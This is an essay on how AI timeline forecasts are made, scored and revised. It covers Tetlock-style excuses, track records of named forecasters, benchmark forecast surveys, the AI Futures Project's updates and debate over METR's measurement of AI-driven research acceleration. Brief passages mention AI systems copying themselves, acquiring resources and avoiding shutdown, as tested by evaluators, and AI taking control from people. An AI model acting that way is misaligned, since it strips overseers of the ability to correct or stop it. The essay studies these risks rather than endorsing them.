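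Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, built this limit into their model. They used an unknown hazard rate to predict when researchers would have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needed, rather than when AGI itself would arrive. They compared this moment to an aircraft starting to taxi towards the runway. Until then, a forecaster has little to go on except elapsed time. Once researchers know roughly how much work is left, the estimated time remaining should generally shrink as they do it, and a forecaster who still gives the same estimate every year has to explain what went wrong with the work.

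A little information about how much work remains can outweigh decades of elapsed time. In Davidson's example, Laplace's original rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. If a forecaster knew in 2020 that two independent problems remained unsolved after 64 years of effort, the chance would fall to 4%, or to 0.8% with three such problems. Evidence that most of the problems had been solved and that the rest were being solved quickly would raise the chance.

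Davidson's estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% if the only new information is that AGI had not arrived by 2025. To raise 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 21 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it will not. People can reasonably disagree about whether AI research has supplied evidence that strong. But a sceptic who has said "thirty years" since 2016 can no longer defend that number by pointing out that AGI has not arrived, and has to argue that the progress of those ten years is almost no evidence of how much is left to do.

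## How forecasters react to errors

People can correct a forecast only after they learn it was wrong, and for most of the history of AI that took decades. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, and Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Forecasters can now learn of their errors sooner, because many have made numerical predictions about particular tests with deadlines only a year or so away, and some of those deadlines have passed.

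### What experts need in order to learn

Psychologists have a fairly good idea of when to trust expert judgment. James Shanteau compared professions in 1992 and concluded that chess masters, astronomers and livestock judges tend to judge well, while stockbrokers and parole officers tend to judge badly. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, who had long documented errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied the often excellent intuition of firefighters, tried to work out why they disagreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the expert works in surroundings regular enough to learn from and has had long practice with quick, clear feedback.

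Armstrong and Sotala drew on this research for a checklist of ten properties that help or hinder expert judgment. Only one clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that everyone expects some mistakes. Several others work against them: the event happens once, nobody has seen the machine, and experts disagree about what they are looking at. The lack of feedback is a bigger problem than any of these. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year can check whether it rained on about 70% of such days. Someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years for a single result.

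A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by breaking the question into parts or by making short-term predictions to test their own judgment. Armstrong and Sotala named a few people who did so, including Kurzweil, but were surprised by how many did not. They gave two examples of forecasts based on feeling alone, Good's from 1962 and one of Armstrong's own.

They also thought it mattered whether AI needed hard work or new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they aren't working on it themselves, but it is very hard to predict when someone will have an idea. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, and took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not imminent. The proof came fourteen years later, with the help of AI. This doesn't undermine their point, since hardly anyone predicted it.

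### "Almost right" and "only the timing was off"

Feedback doesn't help forecasters who explain their errors away. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about twenty years, then went back to many of those whose forecasts had failed. These experts gave a few kinds of reasons for keeping the theory behind their forecast. Some said they had almost been right. For example, an expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point out that the 1995 independence referendum failed by about one percentage point. Others said that only the timing was off, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that the conditions their forecast depended on had never been met.

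Any of these explanations can be true. Tetlock suspected bias because experts used them in one direction only. Those whose forecasts had come true rarely said they had almost been wrong. Experts also changed their minds less than they should have, given what they had said earlier about how much they would learn from the outcome.

AI is an unusually good test of the timing defence because some failed forecasts eventually came true. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online catalogue, lists this as false, since no computer beat the champion until 1997. Simon and Newell were right that it would happen, but it took 39 years instead of ten. If Simon's 1960 forecast about human work were late by the same factor, machines would be able to do any human work by about 2038. One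 case can't establish a correction factor, but it shows that a forecast wrong "only" about timing can be decades late, and a forecaster who allows unlimited lateness can never be wrong.

A more recent example comes from the blogger jessicata, who scores public predictions about AI every year. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year, and added, "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." In the second statement, Musk pushed the date back by up to a year without explaining what had gone wrong with his first prediction.

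Forecasters who say they were wrong only about timing are more convincing when the delay is short and the event is specific. The AI commentator Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but another OpenAI system solved one in September 2026. McLau was wrong about the year and the model, but his forecast was much closer than those of most researchers.

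Sceptics can also defend a failed forecast, usually by saying that the achievement is not the one that matters. Ord has argued that AI is starting to automate mathematical proof but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields of study. This observation is reasonable, and Ord was not using it to excuse a failed prediction. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, replied that one could also say that AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. Ord's distinction would count as a successful prediction for a critic who had said in advance that proofs would come before good questions, but as a defence of the kind Tetlock described for one who had said that proofs were out of reach.

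### Kurzweil, Legg, Moravec and Hinton

Some well-known forecasters have kept the same date for decades. Kurzweil has described a computer passing the Turing test by 2029 as one of his "key (and consistent) predictions", in a passage that Armstrong and Sotala quote. He first gave that date in 1999, and has placed the singularity in 2045 since 2005. Neither date has passed, so he has not had to react to missing one. The hardware trend he based them on has also continued well enough that, by his own reasoning, he had little cause to change them.

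Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has put the arrival of AGI at around 2028 since about 2009. In a 2025 remark that jessicata lists, he noted that this now meant "a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years!" Keeping the same date can require strong new evidence. Suppose a forecaster in 2009 gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by the end of 2028. If 2025 ends without AGI, 60 percentage points remain, and ten of those fall in the next three years, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 drops from one in two to one in six. To return to 50%, the forecaster needs evidence that is five times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it will not. Progress since 2009 may well be evidence that strong, but then the date has stayed the same because two large updates in opposite directions cancelled out.

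Moravec moved his date later. In 1988 he expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. In a 1999 *Scientific American* article, he expected a robot with human intellectual abilities by 2040, so the predicted wait grew from 22 years to 41. He still based his case on the growth of computing power and expected machines to overtake people. Between 1998 and 2014, Bostrom also became more cautious about dates, though he denied that his first paper contained a forecast.

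The neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton shortened his forecast and revised the beliefs behind it. In May 2023, on leaving Google, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that "Obviously, I no longer think that." Within days he was estimating five to 20 years, without much confidence. The latest language models had impressed him, and he had come to believe that digital networks might learn better than brains because many copies of a network can share what each has learned. He began to warn publicly that AI might take control from people.

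All four revised or kept their forecasts based on the progress they could see, rather than in reaction to a missed deadline. Moravec revised his forecast eleven years before its 2010 date, and Hinton's old date was still decades away when he changed it. This is sensible when the real feedback comes so late, but it depends heavily on each person's judgment of what counts as progress. Hinton and Legg watched the field from inside the same company for years, yet their dates were still decades apart in 2022.

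### The first forecasts with scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was among the first attempts to collect AI forecasts that could be scored soon afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about dangers up to the year 2100, along with many questions that would resolve within a few years. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. The result surprised both groups, though the experts less so.

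On this one question, the experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. An observer who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to one on this evidence alone. That is a noticeable shift, but it falls well short of proving that the experts are better at forecasting AI. Williams contrasts the superforecasters' failure with a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. However, it is easy to find a good scenario afterwards by ignoring the many bad ones.

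The research group Epoch AI had a larger set of answers to work with. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would be by the end of the year, in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress:

| | When people made their forecasts | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
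| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were not representative of the public or even of AI researchers. Most heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would turn out extremely badly. Even so, their benchmark forecasts were good, and slightly too low on balance. They had some help with FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced a score of 24% while the survey was open.

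The forecasters were much worse at predicting revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure. The three companies' true revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure, but it grew 4.8 times. The forecasters made the opposite mistake on public concern, expecting Americans to worry about AI far sooner than they did.

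Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups over a longer period, the eighteen months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic. Todd thinks a simple correction would have fixed most of their forecasts, because what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

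Todd, a writer on AI and careers, scored his own forecasts too. In August 2025, as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Months before Todd made his forecast, the people in Epoch AI's sample had predicted 40% for the end of 2025. On this benchmark, at least, a self-selected group of enthusiasts and worriers was much more accurate than a carefully assembled panel.

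Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI solved one 21 months later. If the chance of success is the same every year, a median wait of thirty years implies about a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

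jessicata's list gives a very different impression. It includes eleven scored predictions about 2025, eight of which expected too much of AI and one too little. AI was not smarter than any single human, did not replace half of all white-collar jobs, and did not score 75% on a difficult exam on which the best model managed 37%. Marcus did well here, with a correct prediction that no AI system would complete more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. jessicata points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect AI to impress, so the list is not a fair sample of opinion. Todd's "almost everyone" has a similar limit, because the panel asked large numbers of people who would never have announced a prediction on their own.

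People can disagree about whether a prediction came true. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false and rejected counting lines as a measure, but a reader replied that Amodei may have meant the number of lines. Another reader thought the latest model could already do one of Marcus's tasks, writing 10,000 lines of working code. Benchmarks avoid most of these disputes, which is one reason forecasters have learned more from them than from predictions about jobs or superintelligence.

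### Correcting a forecast, and correcting it too far

Todd identified two mistakes behind his early forecasts. He had assumed that AI progress, which has been faster since 2024, would slow about halfway back to its old rate. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it seems. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. AI forecasters who get quick feedback can learn from it, much as weather forecasters do.

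A good record in one year has not guaranteed good forecasts in the next. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, came third among the 421 people in Epoch AI's sample. On 14 January 2026, she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could manage about five hours, and her forecast was already above the long-run trend, which implied slightly under 20. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called the forecast much too conservative. A new model had reached about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would be enough to reach 24. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few tasks of that length and the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. She changed her mind anyway, which seems right, since a noisy result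 can still be good evidence about which way to revise a forecast.

Others had to correct in the opposite direction. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that AI might be handling eight-hour tasks by August 2025. It was not, and he judged that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Task length was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically. AI reached the eight-hour mark about half a year later, between the two models in Cotra's comparison. Anyone who had ruled out the fast scenario that August would have been wrong again within months.

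Many people's forecasts swung in 2025. According to Wiblin, short timelines spread through the AI world early that year, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but by the second half of the year forecasts were even later than before those models appeared. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) charts the same drift and sharp reversal in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. As the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains, newspapers had exaggerated the drift by comparing the group's old most likely year with a new median.

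When forecasters move their predicted dates later and then earlier again within two years, they seem to be treating each new model as decisive, which is the opposite of stubbornness. Mowshowitz sees some of both faults in the revisions of November 2026. He thinks many people were responding to evidence they should have accepted months earlier, since AI companies had already been reporting faster research, while others overreacted and treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

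### Changing more than the date

So far, forecasters' accuracy scores have not shown whom to believe about superintelligence. Epoch AI split its forecasters into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave it 3%. When the organisers scored the early questions in 2025, they found no clear link between participants' accuracy and their views of the long-term risk.

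A forecaster can have a late date for HLMI because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they expect fast progress but think benchmarks leave out most of what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They disagree mainly about what a high benchmark score means, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not narrow their disagreement.

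Forecasters who have admitted being wrong have mostly changed their dates and kept their other beliefs. The clearest case is Christiano, who in November 2026 gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

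Patel changed his forecast more. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030 and thought it possible within a year. He had also come to believe that automated AI research would produce a great deal of progress in a single year, which changed his estimate of how quickly superintelligence would follow. AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023 the models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that this kind of ability is more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and gain little from working through random conjectures, whereas an AI company can use any method that improves training, even if no one understands why it works.

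But Patel kept the argument that had made him expect a long wait. Eleven days after the essay, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) insisted that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness, as he had been saying for a year and a half. He still thinks it "totally wrong" that a model like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He now thinks, however, that AI can speed up AI research without these learning abilities, and that the research will then produce systems that have them. Unlike Tetlock's experts, who kept a theory by explaining away a failed forecast, Patel kept his theory while accepting that the forecast had failed, and he identified the assumption that had linked the two.

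Erdil has moved less, though more than one might expect of a leading sceptic of short timelines. In 2025 he put the chance of full automation of remote work within ten years at around 30%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo, his median for full automation was 2040, and he saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. The two agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needed a plan either way.

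For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo could still say at the end of 2027 that only the timing was off, but Erdil's laundry prediction will be easy to check.

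## Disagreements that new evidence does not settle

Forecasters who agree about next year's AI can still disagree about superintelligence, and scoring their short-term predictions has so far done little to narrow that disagreement. Fisher and Severini think this is unsurprising, because a better understanding of AI can't settle a disagreement about how technology changes over history.

Proponents and sceptics can each be divided into strong and weak by how much certainty they claim. Vinge counts as a strong proponent because he thought the Singularity inevitable, and Bostrom as a weak one because he thinks superintelligence likely. Modis counts as a weak sceptic because he makes long-range forecasts himself and expects only that growth will level off. A strong sceptic, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubts that long-range forecasts are worth making.

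Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who takes a position on machine superintelligence has to answer three questions, even if only by assumption. These are whether intelligence is possible outside biology and we could recognise it, how long a period a prediction can reasonably cover, and whether technology will keep growing exponentially. They hold that none of the answers can be proved scientifically. They wrote in January 2025, and AI has changed enough since then that we can test whether the questions are still as open as they thought.

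### Changing the test after a machine passes it

It has become easier to judge whether machine intelligence is possible, at least for people who judge a machine by what it does. Fisher and Severini's main example of someone who rules it out is Searle, whose argument did not limit what machines could do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore evidence about the abilities in Bostrom's definition, but it does not count for or against Searle's view.

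Fisher and Severini think intelligence depends partly on the observer's beliefs. They point out that computers have long been far better than people at many calculations without anyone calling them intelligent, so high scores alone may not persuade an observer that a machine is intelligent.

The history of AI gives some support to this, because people have often treated a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine did it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Proponents complain that sceptics who keep changing the test can never be proved wrong.

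But sceptics who drop a test after a machine passes it may be correcting a bad test. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to discuss poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do almost nothing else. After that, it would have been a mistake to keep treating chess as a test of general intelligence.

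Suppose someone in 1979 had thought that a generally intelligent program was certain to become world chess champion and that a narrow one had a 5% chance. A win would then have favoured general intelligence by 20 to one. Deep Blue showed that a narrow program could win almost as surely, so the ratio fell to about one to one. This correction is legitimate because it relies on how Deep Blue worked and what else it couldn't do. A critic who drops a test merely because a machine has passed it doesn't have that justification.

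The tests that AI passes now are harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the same general-purpose models write software, prove theorems and hold conversations. A sceptic can still say that these tests leave out something important, as Ord did about asking good questions in mathematics. This objection is more convincing if the sceptic names the missing ability in advance and says what would count as having it.

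Surveys avoid most of this argument by defining milestones in terms of tasks and costs. A forecast can then prove right or wrong even if people disagree about what intelligence is.

### How far ahead to look

People who choose very different periods have trouble refuting each other. Kurzweil's trend starts with the Big Bang, while Acemoglu deliberately looked only ten years ahead. Fisher and Severini see no agreed method for choosing between them.

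The choice of period matters less now that many proponents predict superintelligence within a few years. Anthropic, for example, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction in a falsifiable form and gives it a chance of about 6%. Someone who rejects all long-range forecasts can still debate that estimate. The choice of period remains important for predictions about what happens after powerful AI arrives, because those developments may take much longer.

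In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its 2022 tournament by testing whether long discussion could close such a gap. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. They recruited eleven people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and eleven who were concerned that it would. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

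Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, had recommended them. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

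| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI causes extinction or other severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

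Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart.

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap within a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

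Such questions tend to do little to reduce disagreement, for a mathematical reason. A consistent forecaster's estimate today is the average of the estimates they would give after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Two people may assign the same probabilities to the answers, and the one who is more concerned now may stay more concerned whatever the answer. If so, the average gap between them afterwards is the same as the gap today. The answer can reduce their disagreement on average only if they assign different probabilities to the possible answers. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI while disagreeing about extinction. Similarly, the 2023 participants gained little from questions about AI's near-term economic effects or most of its abilities.

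The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and its main question was about catastrophe, but it supports part of Fisher and Severini's account. The groups agreed that AI could surpass people at nearly all cognitive work this century, but their dates for when AI would become the dominant force were 405 years apart.

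### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Fisher and Severini explain the dispute about growth as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up further progress. Growth accelerates if innovations win, because each one makes the next easier, stagnates if bottlenecks win, and stays roughly steady if neither does. They cite economists who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, in which case society would have to double its research effort over the same period to keep progress steady.

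Some recent AI data point the other way, such as the faster growth since 2024 in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A sceptic can accept the faster growth and still call it the steep part of an S-curve, so it helps to follow one group through several revisions of its forecasts to see how forecasters use such data.

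The AI Futures Project has published its reasons for each one. Its main milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These are the dates by which two of its members, Kokotajlo and Lifland, gave that milestone even odds:

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
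| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again | Slightly earlier again |

By November 2026 the group gave the milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The AI Futures Project recounts that during 2025 Lifland moved his forecast later after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027, the scenario the group had published that April.

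The forecasts changed direction in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after new models kept up the rapid growth in task length. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the requirement for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. He had thought this would require completing three-year tasks 80% of the time, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the task length to one year. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

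Proponents also change their tests. In August, the group added two other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programming, because nobody knew what task length would be enough to replace programmers. Its worst prediction had been about public concern about AI, and the group wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure this. These reasons are sensible, as were the reasons for no longer treating chess as a test of general intelligence. But if proponents make their tests easier when a model is impressive and sceptics make theirs harder when a model passes, the same model can increase their disagreement.

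Forecasts that use the new programming measure depend heavily on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers now. If AI makes programmers *u* times as fast, then in the simple version of the model *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. With his rough lower bound for the current speed-up, 1.04, it takes almost nine doublings, or 44 months. Two people who agree on the trend and the target could still disagree by nearly two years about the date.

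### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the largest single influence on the November forecast. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main calculation. Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

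The estimate of how much progress has sped up depends on debatable choices. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, as possible explanations for the lower figure. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

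METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration. The 80% figure for AI's share was more of a guess, and it applied only to the acceleration at the time of the study, since other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Part of this dispute therefore remains open because most of the people arguing about it can't see the data.

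How much the report changed people's minds depended on what they had expected. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to imply that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised and revised his views only slightly.

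### What each side adds to the evidence

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, only together with other assumptions. To predict superintelligence in 2027 from METR's measurement, one has to assume at least that AI's effect on research will keep growing and that the resulting AI will become better than experts in fields other than AI research.

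Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the case for continued growth. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training computing power kept growing at its old rate, progress in methods would have to triple for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of each, tripling it without extra experiments takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra's final estimate, which was very uncertain, was that AI was making researchers about ten times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had put the speed-up at about twelve times.

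If AI already helps that much, better AI should help even more, and Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This lends some support to Cotra's assumption, although the detailed analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

Tadepalli disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but it did not rule out experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to

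*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour and *C* is experimental compute. Suppose that progress in methods became 2.5 times as fast. If compute stayed on its old trend, labour would have to be 5.3 times as productive, but with twice as much compute, a factor of 3 would be enough.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could reply that AI caused the extra compute, if the company bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive. The distinction between AI and compute still matters for a forecast, because a company can copy software almost for free but has to pay for compute and wait for it to be built.

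Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers anywhere near ten times as productive. In the equation, even a sevenfold gain in labour is worth about as much as an elevenfold gain in compute, so if Anthropic's AI models provided that gain, it should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing the models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up only 30% of their team's compute to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a gain in labour of about 1.3 times. This result is a good reason to distrust the informal polls, but it does not fully answer Cotra, because it leaves out any help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2, and the two companies may differ.

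New data could settle most of this disagreement. Anthropic knows how much experimental compute it used, and an experiment could measure how much faster its researchers work with AI.

Tadepalli's main objection would hold even if all of METR's measurements were correct. For their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues ran several simple extrapolations and also filtered their existing model's simulations, keeping only those that matched METR's estimates. This filtering can change the expected date of a superhuman AI researcher, but it can't test an assumption that every simulation shares. Tadepalli says the model assumes that the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field is one more milestone of AI research. People who expect a long wait usually reject this assumption, because data from other fields may be harder to collect.

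Suppose two people read METR's report and both raise their estimate of the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 from 20% to 70%. The first thinks that if one arrives that year, AI has a 70% chance of beating top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The second puts that chance at 10%. The first person's overall estimate rises from 14% to 49%, and the second's rises from 2% to 7%. Both estimates grew by a factor of 3.5, but the gap between them widened from 12 to 42 percentage points.

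New evidence seems able to help resolve this disagreement, although Fisher and Severini would expect such disagreements to persist. If AI research keeps accelerating, people will be able to see whether AI improves as quickly in fields where data is scarce and answers are hard to check. Neither side has much evidence yet. The Project built its assumption into its model, and Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in such fields plausible but admits to not having thought about it nearly enough to join the debate.

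## Who makes predictions and what they gain

Lifland's group and Tadepalli read the same METR report and made different assumptions about what it didn't cover. Where people work, whom they talk to and who pays them may affect which assumptions they find natural. If so, a prediction could persist because each generation of forecasters recruits people who already believe it, or because forecasters benefit from repeating it, though these explanations are hard to test.

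### Who enters the field and who speaks up

People who expect general AI soon have more reason to work on it than people who expect it in a century. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* points out that this alone can bias a field's predictions, even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose a thousand students guess when human-level AI will arrive, some too early and some too late, and their guesses average 2070 with a standard deviation of 20 years. If only the hundred with the earliest dates go into AGI research, the average prediction in that field will be about 2035.

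This could explain why AGI researchers have predicted much earlier dates than other AI researchers, but so could better knowledge of AGI research. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, notes that the research may be very promising and that the people closest to it may be the ones who notice. The guide also uses the gap between the two groups' median dates, a few decades, as a rough upper limit on the bias. That limit may be too low, because other AI researchers also chose to work on AI and may share some of the optimism. In the same collection of predictions, people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists gave a median date of 2101, fifty years later than AI researchers outside AGI, but there were only a handful of them.

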